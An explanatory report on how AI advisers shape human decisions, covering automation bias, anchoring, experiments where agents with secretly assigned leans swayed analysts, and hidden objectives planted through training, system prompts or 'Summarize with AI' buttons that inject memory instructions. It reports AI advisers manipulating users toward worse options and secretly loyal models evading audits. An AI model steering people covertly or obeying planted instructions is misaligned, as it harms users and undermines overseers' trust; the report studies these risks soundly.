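# Near-term risks from human-AI decision-making, including the manipulation of decision-makers

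## What joint human-AI decisions are and how they can go wrong

A joint decision is one that a person formally makes but that an artificial intelligence (AI) has helped to frame, analyse or recommend. Examples include a doctor signing a treatment plan that software proposed and a minister acting on a briefing that a chatbot drafted. Here, "AI adviser" means any system whose output feeds into such a decision, whether a chatbot, an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) or an older decision-support tool.

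By the time a person signs off on a decision, an AI adviser may have influenced which question they are answering, which evidence they see and which options look sensible. The person still usually carries the responsibility. A joint decision like this can go badly wrong without the AI pursuing aims of its own or escaping human control, which are the concerns in much of the public argument about dangerous AI.

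### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a labour ministry has run a training programme for unemployed young people for three years. Its funding ends in December, and an official has to decide whether to extend the programme.

She first has to settle what she is deciding. She could ask whether the programme helps its trainees, or whether the same money would help them more if the ministry spent it on something else. A programme can help its trainees and still be a worse use of the money than an alternative. If she asks a chatbot to outline the decision, the headings it returns will reflect one of these questions or a blend of them, and her staff will then fill them in. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, a 2025 survey, lists the framing of social problems among AI's potential benefits to policymaking. Framing is also the stage at which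 influence is hardest to find afterwards, because the file doesn't show which questions nobody asked.

Next, the official needs evidence from earlier evaluations, studies of similar schemes abroad and replies to a public consultation. AI tools can now do most of the reading. The OECD's *AI in policy evaluation* describes systems that break a research question into smaller ones, answer them in turn and write up a report. A researcher who used to produce a few reviews from scratch could then check and build on dozens. Other tools group consultation replies by theme, flag outliers and rank policy options by the preferences they detect. The official can check what such a summary contains, but she would have to read the sources herself to find out what it leaves out.

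Analysis is more technical, so it is harder for her to follow. To know whether the programme worked, she needs an estimate of how the trainees would have fared without it. Where no comparison group exists, machine learning can predict those outcomes from past data. The OECD cites a study that used this method to estimate the cost of a British carbon tax on power stations and how far it cut emissions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, so later events won't directly show whether the prediction was wrong. A modest change in the assumptions could change the estimated result from success to failure.

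Then the adviser drafts a recommendation that lists the options in some order, with reasons for each, and perhaps a one-page version for the minister. The official approves it, amends it or sends it back. How closely she reads it depends on her time, her expertise and how often the adviser has been right before. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

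The last stage is feedback. If she extends the programme, somebody tracks the results, and an AI system may do that too, in close to real time. An adviser that recommended the extension and also picks the indicators of success can unintentionally hide its own mistake, because the same blind spot affects both the recommendation and the indicators. If she ends the programme, there are no further results to track, and a wrong decision to stop may never be discovered.

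These stages affect one another. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) divides the working relationship, rather than the single decision, into task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption, and describes how a failure in one leads to a failure in the next. When an organisation divides the work badly and leaves its staff only to click a button at the end, they lose track of the situation. Fluent and confident output then leads them to settle early on a flawed conclusion, and without good feedback they never learn where the system is weak. This model is a synthesis of other people's findings, proposed for later testing. For the ministry, it implies that a careful official at the approval stage cannot easily make up for a question that was badly framed at the start, because she would have to reopen it.

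In the OECD's figures for 2023, 70% of the countries covered had used AI to improve internal government processes, but only 33% had used it to design and carry out policy. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reviewed 200 government uses of AI and found relatively few in policy evaluation. The training programme is therefore somewhat ahead of documented practice. However, the adoption figures are three years old, and a count of official projects would miss civil servants who paste reports into general-purpose chatbots. The OECD is enthusiastic about AI in government, but warns that flaws in AI systems can be hard to identify and that, if officials defer too much, one system's errors can spread through a whole administration.

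### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

At any of these stages, an AI adviser may not only inform the official but also move them towards an answer. How it does so matters as much as whether the answer is right. Most of the terms for describing this come from two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) set out these terms, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) refined them to make manipulation measurable. The table gives their distinctions, with examples from the training programme.

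| Term | Meaning | What an AI adviser might do |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication | Argue for the extension, by fair means or foul |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject | Show that trainees found work sooner than similar people did, and attach the data |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by getting round or weakening the person's capacity to reason | Play on the official's fear of blame until she stops weighing the cost |
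| Deception | The kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief | Invent a favourable evaluation |
| Coercion | Force or threats that close off the person's options | Threaten to leak her emails unless she signs |
| Nudging | A change in how the choices are laid out, with every option still open | Put "extend" first and tick it in advance |

Rational persuasion respects the listener, but it can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A single conversation can also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. A fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session, and El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice.

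The most awkward cases for joint decisions lie between nudging and manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though the two figures state the same fact. A briefing on the training programme could contain only true sentences and still determine the decision by which facts it includes. Defenders of nudging reply that some framing is unavoidable, because one option has to come first on the page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) responds by comparing this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately shoves a rival for his job out of the door. An adviser likewise has to put the options in some order, but that does not make every reason for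 choosing the order acceptable.

Philosophers disagree about what all forms of manipulation have in common. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure short of coercion, but each definition misses obvious cases. Nagging, for example, involves no trickery, yet most people would call it manipulative. The DeepMind definition mainly treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, and partly as trickery. It suits on-screen text reasonably well, but it fits open pressure less well, such as when an assistant keeps returning to a point the user has already rejected.

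### Why a failed attempt can still wrong someone

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes what a person believes or does, and the change is bad for that person. Process harm comes from the attempt to subvert the person's own deliberation, whether or not it succeeds. In their view, manipulation always does process harm and is therefore wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that this harm counts against the act even when a weightier reason, such as saving lives, might justify it.

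An attempt at manipulation can be wrong even if it fails. Suppose the adviser plays on the official's fear of blame, but she notices, sets the remark aside and decides on the merits. Neither the programme nor her career has suffered, so damage can't explain what was wrong with the attempt. Nor does damage easily explain why most people object to manipulation that benefits its target. Many writers appeal instead to autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life by one's own reasons, but the official's autonomy is intact too. The explanation that best covers failed attempts is an older one, with roots in Kant, that the manipulator treats a person as a device to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulators see reasons as "causal levers", and that to them a bad reason that works is as good as a sound one. On this view, the adviser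 treated the official as a device by trying to exploit her fear, even though the attempt failed.

Not everyone accepts this. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes a separate right, and Shlomo Cohen argues that it is not even typically bad, because so much ordinary tact depends on it. These objections challenge the "always" in the DeepMind account more than they challenge the weaker claim that a failed attempt *can* wrong someone. The case of the official depends only on the weaker claim.

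Counting attempts also has a practical advantage, because a developer can measure before release how often a model uses manipulative tactics. The effects of those tactics on people's lives become visible only later, if at all. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act instead goes by outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An AI adviser that used small manipulations on a million people, none of whom suffered much, could fall outside that prohibition while still doing process harm to each of them.

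### Harm without a goal behind it

Kant's explanation is hard to apply to software because it condemns an attitude, and a language model may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whatever makes users buy more, or vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could well settle on methods that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One can deny that manipulation requires intent, insist that it does and call this something else, or trace the fault to designers who did not take enough care. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining manipulative outputs as those that exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways *likely* to degrade a person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues do write of "deliberately" circumventing reason, but they measure the model's behaviour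 and the change in the people who talk to it. For joint decisions, defining manipulation by its likely effect is more useful, because the official's judgement suffers equally whichever view of machine minds is correct. This definition does not settle the separate question of blame, which falls on people.

An AI has goals of its own if it pursues objectives across many situations that nobody gave it, even against the wishes of the people who run it. An adviser told to find savings in the ministry's budget has an objective, but somebody gave it that objective and can take it away again. People dispute whether any existing system has goals of its own, but an AI without them can still lead the official to a bad decision. If the evidence tool cannot read tables in scanned documents, and the only good follow-up study of the trainees is a scan, the summary will omit it and she may close a programme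 that worked. If the company that sells the adviser also runs training courses and has instructed it to favour renewal, she may renew a programme that didn't work.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), reached a similar conclusion in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He was responding to Père Dubarle, a French Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier book in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a governing machine (*machine à gouverner*) that would gather data on production, markets and average psychology and compute the most probable course of events. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player at every level and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle thought such a system could stay stable through either mass ignorance, which a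 skilled player would exploit, or enough goodwill for people to refer their decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener thought the real danger was that a person or group might use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". The machine itself did not frighten him, because it was far too crude to show a thousandth part of the independent, purposive behaviour of a human being. He added that political leaders might rule without the machines, through techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them, and he thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this. This wording is from the 1954 revised edition. Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, judged the 1950 original more political, and quotes its stated aim of warning against "a purely selfish exploitation"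 of the new machines.

Half of this argument is out of date. Wiener said that the machine's weakness "saves us so far" from its domination, because it could not take account of how variously people behave. The chess programs he had in mind could examine every possibility for two moves ahead, and nobody could rely on that weakness now. The other half, about human misuse, still holds, because a system that copes well with human variety is a better instrument for whoever directs it. Essays by Daniel Kokotajlo and Beth Barnes have since asked what persuasive AI might do in such hands. Wiener also saw dangers beyond human misuse. The same chapter compares a machine that learns to a genie let out of its bottle, under no obligation to decide as its owners would have decided, and the subtitle of his later essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warns of strategies that "baffle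 their programmers". He also foresaw cases like that of the official at her desk, in which people accept the superior dexterity of machine-made decisions without asking much about the principles behind them.

An AI adviser with no goals of its own can still do harm in four ways. First, the official it advises may adopt its position in place of her own judgement without noticing. This is called deference, and it does harm whenever the position is wrong. Second, the adviser's owner, or an outsider who has tampered with it, may have given it a hidden objective, meaning one she doesn't know about. Third, its training may have taught it to please her or to push her, though nobody asked for either. Fourth, whoever directs the adviser may gain power over everyone who uses it to make decisions, even if each piece of advice is sound.

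## Why people adopt an AI's recommendation

An official who consults an AI adviser about the training programme normally expects to make the important choices herself. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that most people assume the same of experts, with the agent writing the code and running the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and what to do next. Two mental habits, automation bias and anchoring, work against this division of labour. Both save effort and often lead to a good answer, so people have little reason to drop them.

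### Automation bias and anchoring

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medical software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the official accepts a summary's claim that trainees found work sooner, although a table in the annex shows otherwise. In an error of omission, she misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the summary might not mention that half the trainees dropped out, and she never asks because nothing on the page gives her a reason to doubt it.

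People usually start deferring to an AI because its advice has been good. If it is right 19 times in 20, they have to check about twenty recommendations to find one mistake, and busy people will start to check less. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists this loss of vigilance after a run of accurate outputs as one way human review fails. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more as it gets harder to confirm an output independently. For example, an official assessing a training programme can look up an unemployment figure in a minute, but she can't easily check an estimate of how the trainees would have fared without the programme. She is therefore likely to defer most on the part of the analysis where she is least able to spot a mistake.

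An AI's explanation mostly makes its recommendation more convincing, unless people can test the explanation. In an experiment cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations whether these were right or wrong, and the teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its survey of the human research that explanations do reduce overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong outputs, when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

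Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, by contrast needs no trust in the source. A person who hears a number or a proposal starts from it and adjusts too little. If the chatbot's draft credits the programme with a six-point rise in employment, the official may think that high and settle on five. If the draft had said two, she might have settled on three and felt just as independent. Experience doesn't remove the effect. In one experiment, recounted in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices, and the prices influenced the agents as much as they did undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

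People do not accept all advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gathers studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their own first judgement, and in which those who overrated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. People also defer to advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. An AI adviser differs from a persuasive colleague mainly because it is available for every step of every decision and usually gives its advice first.

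### What deference does to accuracy

Where a decision has a right answer, one line of arithmetic gives the accuracy of the person and the AI together:

P(final right) = P(AI right) × P(final right | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(final right | AI wrong)

Suppose an AI adviser recommends whether to extend or end each programme and is right about 80% of them. If the official keeps 95% of its right answers and overturns 30% of its wrong ones, her decisions are right in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82% of cases, two points better than the adviser alone. If she defers more heavily, keeping 98% of the right answers but overturning only 5% of the wrong ones, she is right in 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 79.4% of cases. That is slightly worse than the 80% she would get by accepting every recommendation, because she overturns more right answers (1.6% of all cases) than wrong ones (1%).

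*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about sales listings, has names for the two kinds of intervention. A corrective override rejects wrong advice, and a detrimental override rejects right advice. With two possible answers, the team beats the AI alone only if corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones:

P(AI wrong) × corrective rate > P(AI right) × detrimental rate

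To improve on an adviser that is right 80% of the time, a person needs a corrective rate more than four times their detrimental rate. The careful official's ratio was six (30% against 5%), and the deferring official's was two and a half (5% against 2%). If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed nineteen. With the same habits, the careful official would bring the joint result down to about 91.8%, more than three points below the adviser alone. A more accurate adviser is therefore harder to improve on, even for a person whose judgement has not declined.

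The formula leaves out how well she would do without an adviser. If she is right 70% of the time by herself, even heavy deference raises her accuracy by more than nine percentage points. Researchers therefore test both whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, often called augmentation, and whether they do better than either one alone, called synergy.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, mostly on AI that made predictions or classifications rather than generating text. It compared human-AI combinations with people alone and with the better of the two partners, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better partner by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the second result depended on which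 partner was stronger. When the human was stronger, the combination outdid both partners by 0.46; when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The losses came in decision tasks, while content creation tasks showed gains. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which hints that the problem might be passing.

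Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found that the shortfall persists. They used AI agents to find, screen and read the studies, and the new collection has 420 papers and almost no overlap with the old one. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner alone. The second figure comes from only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without outliers. Results vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular ministry or hospital. The agents also included only peer-reviewed work, so the AI systems studied are probably older than those people use now. By the arithmetic above, people would have less to add to stronger systems.

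Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when it came with explanations. This is compatible with the finding that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, accepting more of its advice raises people's average score, even though they also accept more of its mistakes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) concentrated on questions where OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini was least confident, since human help should be most useful there. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily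 be chance (p = 0.213). Participants mostly gained by adopting correct answers, and caught few of the model's errors. They also anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

Xu and colleagues found little room for improvement. Across their wider set of questions, the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, because people also struggle with many of the questions the model gets wrong. However, their participants were members of the public, and some of the questions were better suited to specialists.

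### Whether expertise protects

Specialists should do better on the term that matters most, the chance of being right when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of this, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column of the table applies the team-accuracy formula to those 40 cases.

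| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced readers were more accurate, by about one percentage point. Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even these readers made errors on more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions' error rate of 12 in 40 is specific to the experiment, so the overall figures are not a forecast for a real clinic.

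Other medical studies mostly find that juniors are more vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading X-rays, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, found a much larger protective effect of training (an odds ratio of 0.09), but in a sample of about twenty residents. Juniors also often gain the most from correct advice, so *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes the effect on them as running in both directions. Keeping the tool away from them would also deprive them of that benefit.

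Decision aids can also make skilled people perform worse. When 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool, The Transmitter reports. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result would fit errors of omission, because a reader who would have searched the whole image may search less where the software has marked nothing.

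In all these studies, the experts could reach the answer without the AI. A radiologist, for example, could look at the image again. Many joint decisions cannot be checked this way. The official can review the evidence on her programme again, but she cannot determine from it whether to count the trainees who dropped out.

### An agent with a randomly assigned lean

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested experts on decisions of this second kind. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to do an analysis with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The task was similar to the ministry's. A fictional farming co-operative called Greenfields subsidises a voluntary advisory service for its members' farms, and the board has to decide whether to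 offer the service to everyone or discontinue it. The board wants to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, but it has not said what it means by productivity.

The analysts therefore had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
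| Method | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare their levels and adjust for other differences |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts the same | Farms count by how much they produce |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. This mattered because the board's threshold was only three or four points.

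For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. This preference for one of several defensible options is the agent's lean. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The participants did not know that anyone had assigned a lean. (An adviser told to promote a worse option is a different case.)

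The experimenters chose the agent's lean by flipping a coin in secret, so the analysts' prior opinions could not depend on it. Without any influence from the agent, the analysts would have matched its lean about half the time. They matched it 86% of the time, which means that an agent leaning towards an option raised the share of analysts choosing it by 72 percentage points compared with an agent leaning the other way.

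Participants probably adopted the agent's recommendations partly because many had not yet formed an opinion. KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. On 39% of them, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. For participants with no earlier view, this was a clear case of anchoring. But the agent also influenced people who already had a view. When it contradicted a side they had taken, 60% switched, and contradiction raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points compared with agreement.

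Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Some may have found the arguments convincing and seen no need to say where they came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. Someone reading the report could not tell which had happened and would have no reason to ask.

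The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent leaned towards it, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and with 50 people an effect of that size is hard to tell from chance. The agent may have had more influence earlier, through the four analytical choices. Its leans on those choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory and outside the registered tests, so it deserves less confidence than the 86% figure. It does fit the design of the task, because if each choice can move the estimate across the board's threshold, whoever settles the choices largely settles the recommendation.

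The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun, which gives a weaker guarantee that early results did not shape the plan. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also told the agent to take a side, whereas an ordinary assistant has no such instruction. An ordinary assistant may still favor one side, because the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no side. The trial does not establish how hard an agent with no assigned side would argue for those options.

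The Chinese site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A sample of 50 could miss a moderate difference, so this is compatible with the partial protection seen among radiologists. It is hard to see how expertise would protect people here, though, because it helps them recognise mistakes, and neither option in any row of the table was a mistake.

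The agent was also useful. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for analysts who used it. Because the analysts chose their own group, those who declined the agent may have differed in skill or habits, and 55% of 11 is only six people. Even so, a capable coding agent probably prevents some blunders. A manager who compared the errors in the two sets of reports would reasonably conclude that everyone should use the agent, but this would also hand over most of the judgement calls to it.

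### The same pattern in hiring

Choosing between job applicants is also often a matter of judgement, but here a biased recommendation can lead to unfair treatment. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models used at work, cites an experiment in which people screened candidates with recommendations from a racially biased AI. They selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates without AI help, but chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time when they had its recommendations.

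The "up to" figure is the highest result, not the average, and it is not a rate for hiring in general. The equal selection without AI matters more, because it means the skew did not come from the participants themselves. As with the analysts, each decision might look reasonable on its own. A recruiter can give reasons for preferring one of two plausible applicants, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many choices. A person who approves one shortlist at a time cannot easily make that comparison, so human review offers little assurance that an employer has removed the bias.

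### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to a better-informed adviser is often the right thing to do, and some studies suggest that professionals defer too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. It was the better diagnostician, at least for written cases in which someone else had already examined the patient and noted what mattered, but access to it barely improved the physicians' scores.

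The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists who were given predictions from a tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. The predictions did not raise their performance on average, partly because they often overrode the tool when it was confident. They did so because they didn't know when to trust the tool and when to trust themselves, and more scepticism would not have helped.

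Where there is a right answer, the usual standard is calibration, which means that a person's trust should match the system's reliability in that situation. By that standard, the official should defer when the adviser is right more often than she is on similar cases, unless she knows something specific that it missed. For example, she has a reason to override the adviser if she knows that the only good follow-up study is a scanned document it can't read. A general feeling that the answer seems off is a much weaker reason, and if the adviser is very accurate, overriding it on that basis will usually be a mistake.

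People can defer to an AI too much. If they never override it, the joint result can't be better than the AI's alone, and nobody will catch the unusual case. Accuracy also treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents one disastrous mistake in a thousand cases may be worth keeping, even though she makes the measured result worse. Estimating the AI's reliability also requires tests on comparable cases, which a ministry evaluating its own programme may not have.

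The usual account of overreliance doesn't work for the choices in the Greenfields analysis because, as Herdağdelen and colleagues note, it assumes a ground truth. Without one, "P(AI right)" has no value, and nobody can say whether the analysts relied on the agent too much. For example, the analysts could weight every farm equally, which treats the service as a way to help farmers, or weight farms by what they produce, which treats it as a way to support output. The board may have strong views on which it wants, and the agent would have no better claim to decide even if it knew far more statistics than everyone in the room.

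Analysts have always picked up preferences from their supervisors, textbooks and the default settings of their software, and an analyst with no preference of her own loses little by going along with the agent when both options are defensible. The harm falls on the board, which takes her signature as evidence that somebody with relevant experience weighed the alternatives, when on many of these decisions nobody did. If she had told the board that the result depended on how the farms were weighted, it could have chosen the weighting itself. Checking the report for errors would not have brought up that choice, because the report contained no errors.

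## What happens when an adviser has a hidden objective

The agent in the Greenfields trial argued for options that a competent analyst could defend. An adviser can also have instructions to promote an option that is worse for the person it advises, and not to disclose those instructions. If the company that sells the ministry its chatbot has instructed the chatbot to favour renewal, the official will receive a briefing that looks much like any other.

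### Who can insert one

A developer can train a hidden objective into an AI adviser. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. Researchers can already train such loyalties into models that anyone can download, and audits that check only the model's inputs and outputs miss them. The paper also reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That description fits Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which users caught searching for Musk's opinions in July 2025. According to xAI, the model had no opinion of its own, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. If that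 is right, nobody inserted an objective, but users still got answers shaped by Musk's views.

A business that deploys another company's model has an easier way to give it a hidden objective: the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally never see. Two cases also involve Grok, though xAI both makes and runs it. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Users noticed the May change within hours because the answers were absurd. The February change only removed sources, so the answers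 looked normal, and users discovered it by getting the chatbot to reveal its instructions.

When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that it would label the ads and that they would not affect the answers. A chatbot would have a hidden objective if its answers favoured whoever paid, unlike one that only showed labelled ads beside them. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reviews two recent tests of that possibility. In one, persuasive chatbots led more people to select sponsored products, and telling people about the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. The other found that commercial incentives could make the models themselves favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

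Outsiders can give an assistant a hidden objective without access to the model if they can get it to read their text. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The buttons also passed the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stored this instruction could favour the company in later conversations on other topics, even though neither the assistant's maker nor the user had chosen that preference.

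How somebody gave the adviser its hidden objective matters to the official. Her ministry could demand to see a supplier's system prompt, but the prompt would not reveal a loyalty from training or a sentence planted on a web page. Most of the experiments below use the system prompt, since a researcher can write one in an afternoon. They measure how a hidden objective affects people once it is in place, but provide little evidence of how easily somebody could get one past a competent auditor.

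### Advisers rewarded for the wrong answer

On 14 September 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, in a project of the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants considered either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker or weight-loss medication to choose, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best under the circumstances and three to be worse in recognisable ways. A bad purchase might be a product that did not exist, one that was oversold or one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The bad ways of coping were avoidance, self-blame and venting without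 reflection.

Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One group had a neutral adviser. The second group's adviser had a hidden objective, written in its prompt as a score: 100 points if the user ended up with a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and 0 for the best one. The third group's adviser had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics to choose from. The advisers also had the participants' personality profiles. A chatbot meeting a user for the first time would not have these, but one with a long memory of its user might have something similar.

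Compared with the neutral adviser, the advisers with hidden objectives multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional decisions. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose badly "five to eight times more often", which overstates the result by treating odds as probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would prefer the bad option anyway, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying them by five gives 1.25, or about 56% of people. That is a little under three times as many, which is still a very large effect for one conversation.

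Most participants went on to describe the adviser as helpful, as Nonalgorithmic reports:

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective with influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The 233 participants were split across three advisers and two kinds of decision, so each of the six groups had about 39 people, and one person changes a group's percentage by more than two points. The small gap between 87.2% and 86.5% therefore doesn't prove that users can't tell the difference, and a few participants said, unprompted, that they suspected an ulterior motive. But a company surveying any of the six groups would have found at least three-quarters of the users satisfied.

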